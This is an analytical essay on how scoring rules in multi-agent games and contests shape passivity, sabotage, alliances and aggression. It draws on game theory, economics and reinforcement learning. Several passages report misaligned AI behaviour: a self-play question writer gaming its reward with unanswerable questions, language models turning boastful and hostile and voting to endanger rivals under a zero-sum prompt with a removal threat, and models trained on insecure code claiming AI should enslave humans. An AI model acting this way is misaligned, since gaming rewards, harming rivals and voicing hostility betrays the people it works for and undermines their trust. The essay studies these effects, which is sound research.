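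Waiting worked less well in the official version of the game, which has a different scripted opponent. There the passive agents, trained only by reinforcement learning, won 74% of their games, drew 22% and lost 4%. The more active imitators won 78%, drew 12% and lost 10%. The passive agents were harder to kill, but more of their games ran out of time. Their average reward was 0.70, against 0.68 for the imitators. If draws had counted as −1, the averages would have been 0.48 for the passive agents and 0.56 for the imitators. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they show only how much the comparison depends on the value of a draw.

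Weil and colleagues expect passive agents to fail against stronger opponents. They also report, without giving figures, that agents trained against copies of themselves became passive in preliminary experiments, so weak opponents may not fully explain the passivity.

#### Passive teammates

In Pommerman's team mode, two agents play against two others. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Skynet* that if one agent kills both opponents while its partner camps in a corner, both get the full reward for winning. An agent can therefore be passive for a different reason than in a free-for-all, where a hider benefits from fights between its rivals.

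To give their agents more guidance, Gao and colleagues added a reward of 0.5 for each enemy's death. The game doesn't record who laid the fatal bomb, so this bonus resembles a rank score more than a kill score. They also trained the team against opponents that never laid bombs and so could not blow themselves up. The team won fewer than 20% of those matches and drew nearly all the rest. Against a team of the standard scripted agents, which do lay bombs, it won 70%.

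### Places and kills in one score

The 2022 Neural MMO contest combined finishing order with a small reward for kills. Sixteen teams of eight agents shared a map, and a team's place depended on when its last member died. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* lists the points:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| First place | 10 |
| Second to eighth place | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Ninth place or lower | 0 |
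| Each final blow to another player | 0.5 |

Coming first rather than second is worth 4 points, the same as killing all eight members of an enemy team. Coming second rather than third is worth only two kills, and teams below eighth place score only from kills. A single kill therefore adds little compared with first place, but a team that killed all 120 of its opponents would earn 60 points from kills, more than the 32 points awarded for all places combined.

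Under this rule, a kill has both terminal and instrumental value, since it earns half a point and brings the victim's team closer to elimination. A team that hides while others fight still benefits in placement from their kills, but it doesn't earn the half points.

The organizers then used another ranking to compare entrants over many matches. They counted how often an entrant came first against built-in teams, and they used TrueSkill to rate entrants against each other based on the finishing order in each match. An extra kill improves an entrant's place in this ranking only if it changes the finishing order of a match.

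Most entrants played cautiously because they thought the 10 points for first place would decide the contest. The winner, realikun, went for kills and came first in every track. According to the organizers, an aggressive team can become much stronger than cautious ones, which gives it an advantage when fighting becomes unavoidable late in the match. This resembles the poker case, where the winner of a fight takes the loser's strength, so waiting is less attractive.

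Aggression helped some teams more than others. Another leading team, passerby, gained more points from combat than the cautious doublez, but took more damage and survived less well. These teams differed in more than their willingness to fight, so the contest can't show how much of realikun's success came from aggression.

### Sharing a fixed reward in Core War

A score can also increase what survivors earn from then on each time a rival dies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score for Core War, a 1984 programming game. Its players are short programs that share the same computer memory and try to crash one another, for example by writing an instruction that stops any process that reaches it. Kumar and colleagues had a language model write and modify programs, and kept the ones with the highest fitness.

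In a battle with N programs and T time steps, the programs still running at each step share N/T equally. The fitness of program i is therefore the sum, over every step at which it is running, of

(N/T) × 1/(number of programs running)

As long as at least one program is running, the payments over the whole battle add up to N, however long each program lasts.

With four programs, the total is 4. If all four survive to the end, each gets 1. Now suppose one program outlives the other three from half-time on. All four get 0.5 in the first half, and the survivor gets the remaining 2 by itself:

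| | All four survive | Three die at half-time |
|---|---|---|
| The lasting program | 1 | 2.5 |
| Each of the others | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

With a plain survival reward of 1/T per step, the program that survives all T steps would score 1 in both cases. Under the shared reward, its score rises by 1.5, which is the total the other three lose.

Each death raises the survivors' reward rate by more than the one before. With four programs running, each earns reward at a rate that would total 1 over a full battle. The rate rises to 1.33 with three programs, 2 with two, and 4 with one. Every survivor gets the increase, no matter which program caused the death, so a program can benefit from other programs' attacks.

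Unlike a rank score, this score also depends on how early the rivals die. An agent benefits most from rivals that enter the battle and crash early. If the other three had died after a quarter of the battle instead of half, the survivor would have received 0.25 + 3 = 3.25. If one of them had never entered, N would have been 3, and the sole survivor from half-time would have received 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 instead of 2.5.

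Kumar and colleagues intended the formula to reward both staying alive and eliminating others. The programs that did best tended to start many parallel processes, which made them hard to kill because an opponent had to stop every one. One evolved program defeated about 80% of the human-written programs it met in one-on-one battles. In these battles, the program that outlives its opponent gets the higher fitness, so the result does not show whether it crashed those opponents or they crashed on their own. Another program copied itself around the memory, which made it harder to kill, while planting fatal instructions for its opponents.

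## When a rival's loss is one's own gain

The shared reward in Core War always adds up to the same total, so whatever one program gains, the others lose between them. A game with this property is constant-sum, or zero-sum if the total is zero. The number of players affects play much more than whether the total is zero, which makes no difference, since adding a fixed amount to a player's score in every outcome leaves its best choices unchanged.

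### Two players

Let u₁ and u₂ be the scores of two players, and suppose that they add up to C however the match goes:

u₁ + u₂ = C

When two players' payoffs always add up to a constant C, player 1's payoff is u₁ = C − u₂, so player 1 gains d by lowering u₂ by d. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives chess and Go as the usual examples, since one player's win is the other's loss.

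A player who wants the highest possible score therefore makes the same choices as one who wants its rival to have the lowest possible score, because both rank all outcomes in the same order.

The score also rewards harming a rival as much as doing well. Suppose two agents each earn their own kills minus the other's. An agent then gains 1 by making another kill or by preventing the rival's next one. It can even gain by reducing its own kills if the rival's fall further. A tactic that reduces the agent's kills by two and the rival's by five raises the agent's score by 3, whereas it would lower a plain kill score by 2.

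*Search Self-play* (2025) trains a language model to look things up by having it play both sides of a zero-sum game, writing questions in one role and searching for the answers in the other. The question writer was supposed to win by finding harder questions, but it could score just as well by writing incorrect ones that nobody could answer. The researchers therefore give the answering side the documents that the question writer found and check whether it can answer from those without searching.

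### Where the fixed total comes from

Neither raw kills nor raw survival time has a fixed total across players. A duel with respawning can end 10–8 or 3–2, and a player who dies keeps its earlier kills. Two agents that both last 300 steps have 600 between them, but if one dies at step 100, the total falls to 400 because the survivor doesn't gain the 200 steps the other lost.

Ranking the agents by either measure creates a fixed total of points. In every pair of agents, the one that did better gets one point, or each gets half a point if they tied. Each pair therefore adds one point to the total, and n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is always n(n − 1)/2. Without the half points, the total would drop whenever agents tied.

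In the made-up match between A, B, C and D, the points come out as follows:

| Agent | Kills | Points for rank by kills | Steps alive | Points for rank by survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 250 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 300 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 850 | 6 |

If all four had hidden until step 300, they would have made no kills and survived 1,200 steps in total, but they would still have shared 6 points for rank, or 1.5 each. But a ranking is coarser than a difference in kills, so depriving a rival of a kill or a few steps of life earns nothing unless it changes the order.

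A reward for winning doesn't automatically make a game constant-sum. In a constant-sum game, no outcome can be better for everyone than another. But in the version of Pommerman where a draw is worth 0, the four agents' rewards add up to −2 when somebody wins and 0 when nobody does, so they could all do better by not fighting.

### More than two players

When three or more players compete for a fixed total of rewards, one player's gain equals its rivals' combined loss, but the player who causes a loss may not be the one who gains from it.

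Suppose that three agents earn 2, 1 and 0 points for finishing first, second and third by kills. Late in the match, A spends its time guarding a weapon that B needs, and this costs B two kills:

| Agent | Kills without A's interference | Points | Kills with it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

B's lost point goes to C. A gains nothing from holding B back, because B was going to finish below it anyway. If A had held C back instead, nobody's points would have changed.

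Even when a player harms a rival who is ahead, other players benefit too. If C had deprived A of five kills, A would have dropped from first to last and lost 2 points. B and C would each have gained 1 point, though B did nothing.

### Subtracting the rivals' average

A designer can make any score zero-sum by subtracting the average of the rivals' scores. If agent i has a raw score x_i in a free-for-all with n players, its reward becomes

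r_i = x_i − (sum of the rivals' raw scores)/(n − 1)

These rewards add up to zero because each agent's reward includes its full raw score, and each of the other n − 1 agents subtracts 1/(n − 1) of that score from its own reward.

An agent still gains 1 by raising its own raw score by a point, but it gains only 1/(n − 1) by lowering one rival's by a point. That is a full point in a duel, a third of a point with four players, a seventh with eight, and less than a hundredth with 128, as in Neural MMO. With more than two players, the rule therefore rewards an agent more for improving its own score than for reducing a single rival's by the same amount. Harming a rival earns as much as self-improvement only when the harm lowers every other rival's score equally, as poisoning the only water on the map might.

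The rule can also give an agent a reason to attack where the raw score gives it none. In the made-up match, D survived all 300 steps and killed A at step 250. Killing A at step 220 instead would have left D's survival time at 300, but D's reward would have risen by 30/3 = 10 because the rule subtracts the rivals' average. B's and C's rewards would also have risen by 10, although both were already dead.

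#### The team version in OpenAI Five

To train OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues subtracted the average of the five enemies' rewards from each hero's reward, reasoning that only one team can win and that whatever benefits one side hurts the other. The subtraction cancels equal gains, so two teams could not both earn reward by collecting gold without fighting.

When a hero dies, its reward falls by 1. Its team's average reward therefore falls by 0.2, and the five opponents gain 0.2 each (1 in total), including any on the far side of the map. The team spirit setting does not change this, because sharing moves reward between teammates without changing their average.

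The earlier estimate of 3.2 for killing a level-10 hero counted only the killer's direct reward. The subtraction also takes 3.2 from the enemy team and adds the victim's death penalty of 1 to the killer's team's reward, so the killer's team gains 4.2 and the enemy team loses the same amount. The death penalty accounts for about a quarter of the 4.2.

Injuring an enemy without killing it also earns reward. Under Berner and colleagues' health formula, an enemy that drops from full health to half loses about 0.56 in reward, and each of its opponents gains 0.11. The opponents lose that gain if the enemy heals.

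A courier carries items to the heroes and can't fight, but when it dies, every hero on its team loses 2. The team's average reward falls by 2, so each opponent gains 2. With full sharing, killing the level-10 hero gives each member of the killer's team about 0.84. At the same stage of a match, killing a courier therefore brought more than twice the immediate reward of killing an enemy hero.

Tencent's one-on-one agent in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a zero-sum reward inspired by OpenAI's. Because there is only one opponent, the reward isn't averaged over a team, so a penalty of 1 for dying gives the opponent a reward of 1.

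### Sabotage as a favor to other rivals

Economists study the same problem in contests for a prize, such as a promotion or a government license. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's performance. It benefits the saboteur because the contestants' chances of winning always add up to 1, so lowering one contestant's chance raises somebody else's.

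Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it occurs in contests with few entrants. A contestant who performs better gains on every rival, while one who sabotages a rival gains only on that rival. The sabotage helps every other contestant just as much, although the saboteur alone puts in the effort.

With n equally good contestants, each has a chance of 1/n. Knocking one out frees that chance for the remaining n − 1 to share, so the saboteur's own chance rises by 1/(n(n − 1)):

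| Contestants | Saboteur's chance before | Saboteur's chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 |

There is little evidence on whether people behave this way. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which the size of the contest did not affect the amount of sabotage. But the experiment is a poor test of Konrad's argument, because each act of sabotage lowered the output of all the saboteur's opponents, so nobody could leave the sabotage to others.

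#### Whom to attack

Contestants are rarely equally strong, and the prizes determine who gets attacked. If only the winner gets a prize, a player gains nothing by harming someone who wasn't going to win, so sabotage tends to fall on the strongest rival. Martin Shubik noticed in 1954 that the most accurate shooter in a three-way shooting match may not have the best chance of surviving, because the other two may both aim at that shooter first. In experiments with three-person contests, players leading before the final round suffered the most sabotage.

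The prospect of sabotage gives strong players a reason to hide their strength. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that it made players in those experiments work less hard in the early rounds. In theory, the most able players may not enter at all.

If everyone except the last-placed contestant gets a prize, the incentive reverses, because each contestant wants to make sure someone else comes last and the weakest is the easiest to keep there. Changing the prizes in a survival game may therefore change which agents are in danger without changing how much fighting there is.

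The size of the prize also matters, even when the total isn't fixed. Spanish football used to award two points for a win and one to each side for a draw, so every match was worth two points in total. When a win became worth three, matches were no longer constant-sum, because a draw was still worth only two in total. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams committed more fouls after the change. The gap between winning and losing had grown, so teams had more to gain from stopping the other side.

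### Alliances

Two players in a constant-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, but when there are three players, two of them can cooperate to gain at the expense of the third. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a simple game called Gifting.

Each of three players starts with five chips of its own color. On its turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. When all the players have used up their own chips, whoever holds the most chips gets a payoff of 1, and players who tie for the most share it. If all three throw away all their chips, they tie at zero and get 1/3 each. If two players swap chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

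Giving a chip away helps a rival, though, and a player who accepts a chip without returning the favor can win outright. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. Both partners do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each has a reason to betray the other, out of greed or fear of being betrayed first.

Agents that learned independently soon stopped giving chips and settled for the three-way tie. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever another agent did. That agent learned to give the program chips, and the pair shared the prize. So the agents could learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but they did not become reliable partners themselves when they were all learning.

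The researchers next let agents offer one another binding contracts. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and each agent's reward rose and fell during training. In a final version, agents could break a contract but incurred a penalty for doing so. They still learned to form alliances, but only after the researchers forced them to sign some contracts during training, because agents could otherwise avoid the penalty by never signing.

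Such dilemmas are common, at least in very small games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games in which each player chooses between two actions. In 54% of them, one player could put the other two in an alliance dilemma by sticking to a fixed strategy.

In a survival game, two agents might form an alliance by leaving each other alone and attacking a third. This eliminates a rival and halves the work for each partner, but if only the last agent standing gets a prize, the partners become enemies as soon as nobody else is left. Each then has a reason to attack the other slightly before that moment. An agent can also harm one rival by helping another, which a count of attacks would not include.

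### Could relative scoring breed spite?

Under a constant-sum score, an agent can gain by harming a rival. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argued in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that training on such a score could also make an agent want to do harm for its own sake. They wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing extreme suffering.

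They define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. The definition covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to harm. The part of their argument that concerns scoring goes like this:

1. A training process puts several agents in one environment and selects the one that performs best.
2. An agent can become the best by making the others perform worse.
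3. An agent with a drive to harm others therefore tends to do well, whether or not its behavior influences what the others do.
4. Training may strengthen that drive, which then becomes one of the agent's goals.

Macé and colleagues worry about preferences in particular because agents tend to preserve them, so a spiteful preference might outlast the training that produced it. A spiteful AI would have less reason to avoid conflict, since it would value its opponent's losses.

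The two-player algebra supports the third step. In a constant-sum duel, an agent that wants its rival to score badly plays exactly like one that wants to score well itself, so the results can't be used to tell them apart. A similar ambiguity in training produced the agents that collected useless keys in Keys and Chests. However, the algebra doesn't show that an agent that wants its rival to score badly also wants to frustrate what the rival wants.

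#### The case for plain self-interest

The obvious reply is that an agent without spite still has enough reason to harm a rival if it wants to win and can see that the harm will help. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favor spite over a wish to win when both produce the same behavior.

Spite and the desire to win produce different behavior when harming a rival brings no benefit, and spite is then a handicap. In the three-agent example, A gained nothing by depriving B of two kills. An agent that only wanted to win would have spent that time on something else. In an eight-player free-for-all where the average of the other seven scores is subtracted from each player's own, an agent that gives up half a point to make one rival lose a full point loses 0.5 and gains back only 0.14. Training should therefore weed out indiscriminate spite in large free-for-alls, and is least able to detect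 it in duels. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) has a loosely similar result. In its evolutionary model of players bargaining over how to divide a sum, spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because a crude drive to harm may be easier for a network to learn than a calculation of when harm helps. If harm nearly always helped in training, the drive would seldom have reduced the network's reward. However, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledge in *A case for model persona research* that trying to encourage or suppress such dispositions could prove misguided, for instance if an AI were a perfectly rational maximizer.

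Macé and colleagues also describe a second route to spite, in which it serves as a threat. Others may give in to an agent known to accept heavy losses in order to hurt them. Selection may favor this preference because it frightens others, even though the agent wants to hurt them for its own sake. This answers a reader's objection, in the comments on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, that spite used as a threat is a means and not an end. But the threat works only if others can tell what the agent wants, and Macé and colleagues note that in the relevant models, selection doesn't favor such preferences when nobody can observe them.

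#### What would help

One remedy they propose is to select agents on absolute rather than relative performance. That helps only if the measure itself is harmless, so time alive would be a better choice than kill count, though both are absolute.

Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. But they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in an AI whose goals have already gone wrong, partly because it is very unclear how training shapes an AI's final goals.

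#### The evidence so far

There is little direct evidence. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents with a reward based on evolutionary success learned early on that attacking the unrelated agents they met always benefited them. Since it did benefit them, agents without any spite would have learned the same thing.

Studies of people provide better evidence that rank alone can prompt harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment in which workers received a fixed wage and learned how they ranked. Given the chance, they spent resources on impairing one another's work, though this couldn't earn them any money. They may have just wanted a higher rank, in which case the harm was again a means to an end. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which is done for material gain, from "nastiness," which economists study with games where players can destroy other people's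 money without benefiting themselves.

One reader of the 2023 post pointed out that the comparison with human evolution needs a training phase in which agents compete, and that language models hadn't had one. Researchers have since built such training. *SPADE* (2026) surveys several examples of models learning by playing against themselves, including in a zero-sum word game called Adversarial Taboo.

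Experiments on malicious traits in language models have mostly studied causes other than competition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* puts more emphasis than its predecessor on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge. The center's list of publications, *Research*, includes experiments in which models trained on examples of insecure code, rather than by outscoring rivals, later gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) leaves the effect of competitive selection on AI dispositions for future study.

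A more informative experiment would train agents on relative scores, then move them to a game that rewards each agent only for its own results and let them give up a little reward to hurt another player. An agent that had learned to harm others only to win should decline, provided it understood that the rules had changed.

### Telling language models that the game is zero-sum

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models that they were in a zero-sum contest and recorded how the models' behavior changed. They did not train or select the models on relative performance.

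Several models discussed the same task over several rounds, each seeing everything the others had written. In the ordinary version, they simply debated. In the competitive version, each model received a prompt describing the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would get no benefits and be "removed from the platform." The prompt also said that completing the task came first.

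The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4. A larger group added six more models. They worked on factual questions that required searching, open-ended research questions, and short persuasive essays. Another language model rated their contributions for four kinds of competitive behavior: boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents, and flattery. In some runs, a neutral judge also commented on the quality of each contribution after every round. With four models, the results were:

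| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Zero-sum prompt | Zero-sum prompt with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Competitive behavior | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Competitive behavior | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Competitive behavior | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

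The prompt increased competitive behavior on every task, and by more than four times on the two tasks with no single right answer. Debates on persuasive essays went off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%, while those on research questions did so slightly less often. Accuracy on factual questions fell slightly. The fair judge made the models more polite but made accuracy worse.

The prompt combined a zero-sum rule, a single winner, and a threat of removal. Ma and colleagues didn't test these separately, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the zero-sum rule. The threat may have mattered more, or the models may have been role-playing in response to the dramatic wording, as GPT-4o may have done in the Sugarscape experiment.

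Boasting was the most common of the four behaviors among the models, followed by inflammatory language and then attacks on opponents. This fits the economics of sabotage, since discrediting one of three rivals also helps the other two, while boasting helps only the boaster. Competitive behavior was somewhat lower with ten models than with four on all three tasks, as Konrad's argument would predict. But the larger group contained different models, and Ma and colleagues don't consider the difference significant.

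Attacks became more common when they were more directly useful. In one version, the models voted on which contribution was the worst. As models were eliminated over the rounds, the votes became more aggressive and included more criticism that seemed intended to put a rival in danger instead of the voter.

After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every model once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked it some questions. When told they had lost, the four models accepted the result at least 98% of the time instead of accusing another model of doing worse, and they praised the others more than 90% of the time. When told it had won, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro criticized the others in 59.6% of cases. Most of the hostility therefore ended with the contest, as one would expect if it had been a way of winning. But praising others on a questionnaire didn't put a model at a disadvantage,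 so the answers are weak evidence of what it would do if it could still hurt a rival.

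## The same game under different scores

Doom, Neural MMO and Pommerman differ in far more than their scores, so comparing their agents is a poor way to learn what effect the score alone has. A cleaner comparison keeps the rules fixed and changes only the players' rewards. Game theorists have analyzed duels between two or three players this way. Fanti made the same kind of comparison with learning agents, in the small arena with the shrinking zone.

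### Three players with one shot each

In a one-round game, three players who never miss act at the same moment. Each either shoots one of the others or fires into the air.

A player can't protect itself by shooting, because anyone who wants to kill it is firing at the same moment. If it earns only by surviving, it gets the same whether it shoots or not. If it earns 1 per kill, it gains by shooting whatever the others do. (Two players who hit the same target might have to share the credit, but a share is still better than nothing.)

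The four scores compare as follows when a player shoots an opponent who would otherwise have survived. Under finishing order, two players who both survive or die together split the point between them.

| Score | Gain if nobody shoots the player | Gain if somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Time alive | 0 | 0 |
| Kills | 1 | 1 |
| Finishing order | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prize for a sole survivor | 1 if the other opponent also dies, otherwise 0 | 0 |

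In the last row, all three players could hold their fire without anyone regretting it, because a single shot would leave two players alive and neither would win the prize. A player who did shoot would be no worse off, though.

Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, analyzed this game with preferences that are closest to finishing order. ("Truel" is the usual name for a three-person duel.) Their players want above all to survive. Next, they want as few opponents as possible to survive, and if exactly one opponent survives, they care which one. The eight possible outcomes then rank like this for each player, where the numbers show only the order:

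| Rank | Does the player survive? | Surviving opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | None |
| 7 | Yes | The one it dislikes less |
| 6 | Yes | The one it dislikes more |
| 5 | Yes | Both |
| 4 | No | None |
| 3 | No | The one it dislikes less |
| 2 | No | The one it dislikes more |
| 1 | No | Both |

If all three hold their fire, each gets an outcome it ranks 5. But any of them could move up to 6 or 7 by shooting someone, at no risk to itself. So all three holding fire is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice.

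A circle of shots is an equilibrium. Suppose A shoots B, B shoots C, and C shoots A. Everybody dies, which ranks 4. If A fires into the air instead, or joins B in shooting C, A still dies but B survives. That ranks only 3 or 2 for A, so A has no reason to change, and neither do the others. Each player gets 4, when all of them could have had 5.

There is one exception to the killing. If two players each dislike the other most, they may shoot each other while the third fires into the air and survives. None of the scores in the table above would reward that mutual dislike.

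More rounds make the result worse. Once two players are left with another round to go, each does better by shooting, so both die. Bossert and colleagues show that nobody survives in equilibrium when all players fire simultaneously over two or more rounds. But if the players could make binding agreements, an agreement not to shoot would be stable, because a player or pair that broke it couldn't stop the others from shooting one of them. Even without such an agreement, a player who alone shoots early gains little, because the duel that follows with the remaining opponent kills them both.

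A longer game gives players who care only about surviving a reason to kill, because a dead opponent can't fire in the next round. This reason applies only to players who expect to be shot at.

### When everyone has to shoot

A survival score can't prevent violence if the rules require it. In *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971), three players care only about their own survival, but they must all fire in every round, though they may miss, and can choose only their targets. Kilgour found that in many cases the game has a single equilibrium, in which the least accurate player is the most likely to survive.

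An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the players hit 30%, 80% and 90% of the time, and each aims at the better of its two opponents until only two are left. The two good shots then aim at each other, and nobody aims at the bad one. Their chances of being the survivor come out as follows:

| Chance of hitting | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| 30% | 80% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 9% |

In the remaining 6% or so of games, nobody survives. No player could improve its chances by switching targets. For example, if the best shooter aimed at the worst shooter instead, it would be more likely to end up in a duel with the 80% shooter.

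Rewarding only the last survivor would not change much here. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) studies a version for any number of players, who take turns and must fire. The sole survivor gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. The paper shows that the game is certain to end, so the only way to survive is to be the last one left. Rewarding players for reaching the end alive would therefore produce exactly the same game.

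#### Firing into the air

The scores separate again if players may decline to shoot. *Quantum two and three person duels* uses a familiar example, in which *Quantum two and three person duels* gives Alice a one-third chance of hitting and Bob two-thirds, while Charles never misses. They fire in that order. Assume that Bob and Charles shoot at each other while both are alive, and that the last two players then shoot until one is dead. Alice's first shot gives her these prospects:

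| Alice's first shot | Chance of surviving | Expected kills |
|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 40% | 0.40 |
| At Charles | 31% | 0.65 |
| At Bob | 26% | 0.60 |

If Alice wants to survive, she should miss on purpose. One of the others will probably be dead by her next turn, and she will then have the first shot in the duel that follows. If she hits Charles, Bob will have that first shot instead. If Alice is rewarded for each kill, she should aim at Charles and accept a lower chance of surviving.

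*Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) simulated a million games with the same order of play for each of many combinations of the two weaker players' hit rates. The weakest player was the most likely to survive across a far wider range of hit rates when it fired into the air than when it aimed at the strongest player.

The advantage of staying out also depends on how the game can end. In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the game ends with no prize if every living player declines to shoot in succession. When the two stronger players move before the weakest, they can both hold their fire, so the weakest must shoot at someone or get nothing. In the resulting equilibrium, the strongest player has the best chance of surviving. This equilibrium requires players to respond to one another's earlier shots, and there are others, including the usual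 one where the two stronger players fight.

Under that rule, players get nothing if the game ends peacefully. If every survivor got the full prize instead, all three could decline to shoot.

### One duel, paid in two ways

Athanasios Kehagias analyzed nearly the same two-player duel with two different payoffs, which allows a more direct comparison. On each turn, either player may shoot, and a shot kills with a fixed probability. The game can go on forever if nobody dies.

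In Kehagias (2023), *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, each player earns 1 for each turn it survives and nothing for a kill. A player that kills its opponent keeps earning 1 per turn, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

If the rival never shoots, the player will live forever, so it gains nothing by killing the rival. But if the rival shoots with any positive probability, the player does best to shoot every turn, because killing the rival is the only way to end the danger. So among strategies that ignore the past, the only two equilibria are for both players never to shoot or for both to shoot every turn.

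With γ = 0.99 and shots that hit half the time, two players who never shoot score 100 each, while two who always shoot score about 34. But even a slight suspicion that the rival might shoot makes shooting the better choice.

Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs*, instead gives a player a reward of *a* for killing its opponent and a penalty of *b* for being killed. Players earn nothing for time alive. A player gains by shooting even when its rival is harmless, because it will eventually hit and collect the reward. Among strategies that ignore the past, the only equilibrium is for both players to always shoot.

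Players can still keep the peace if each threatens to shoot forever once the other has fired. For this to work, dying has to cost enough. When both players hit with probability p, Kehagias's condition reduces to

b/a > 1/(1 − p) + p

When p is one half, the penalty for a death must be more than 2.5 times the reward for a kill. The required ratio is always above 1, so this threat can never prevent fighting when the penalty and reward are equal.

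#### Adding a bonus for kills to pay for survival

Kehagias points out that when players earn rewards for both kills and survival, two peaceful players can still do better than two who always shoot, provided γ is close enough to 1. If the players are equally good shots, each dies as often as it kills, and a player that dies loses an endless life worth 1/(1 − γ). Constant shooting therefore earns a higher score than peace only if the kill bonus is larger than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

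But a bonus far smaller than 100 is enough to make shooting worthwhile. If the rival never shoots, a player that kills it still earns its reward for being alive and gets the bonus as well. Kehagias quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who observed that a player who passes gives the opponent no reason to shoot back for the sake of survival. An opponent who is also rewarded for killing still has a reason to shoot.

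#### Stopping the pay at the first death

All this assumes that the survivor keeps earning. Suppose instead that the game ends, and all earning stops, as soon as either player dies. Kehagias doesn't analyze this version, but holding fire is then the best choice whatever the rival does, because killing the rival ends the player's own earnings just as its own death would. If the rival never shoots, holding fire lets both players earn forever. If the rival always shoots, shooting back only makes the game likely to end sooner.

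Both versions of the game have the same weapons and the same reward per turn, but a nervous player should shoot on every turn in one and never in the other. Fanti's experiments include a scoring change of this kind.

### One arena, several rewards

Fanti's agents push themselves around a walled room and have to touch a target with their weapon to hit it. Besides the healing items, some versions contain boxes, which agents can break and carry away. The reward for each agent at each step is

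r_alive or r_dead, depending on whether it is alive, + r_kill × (kills in this step) + r_death (if it has just died)

The three rewards described earlier set these numbers as follows, and Fanti called them low, medium and high competitiveness:

| Level | r_alive | r_dead | r_kill | r_death | Episode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All agents are dead |
| Medium | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | At most one is alive |
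| High | 1 | −1 | 100 | −100 | At most one is alive |

He trained two agents against each other in four settings, for 10 million steps each. Both agents used the same neural network, so each always faced an opponent that had learned the same things.

| Level | Items | Kills per episode | Behavior toward the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Healing | Below 1, but clearly the most | Attacked when in range, didn't seek it out |
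| Medium | Healing | Almost none by the end | Stopped attacking when it came in range |
| Medium | Healing and boxes | Close to 0 | Attacked only boxes |
| High | Healing and boxes | Close to 0, rising slowly | Inconsistent |

The agents rewarded only for staying alive killed the most, while those given a bonus of 100 per kill made only slightly more kills than the pacifists did. In all four settings, the agents learned to follow the zone and pick up healing items.

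Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. The low and medium settings with healing items differ only in the reward and the ending. The medium and high settings with boxes have the same ending and items. Comparing the low setting with the high one is riskier because the boxes, the ending and three parts of the reward all change.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from one master's thesis, apparently with a single training run per setting, and Fanti notes that he trained at a much smaller scale than related work. He reports kills as curves rather than exact counts. A different random start might have changed the small difference between the medium and high settings, but the change from attacking on sight to sparing the opponent is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it appeared in both medium settings.

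#### How a change of ending made pacifists

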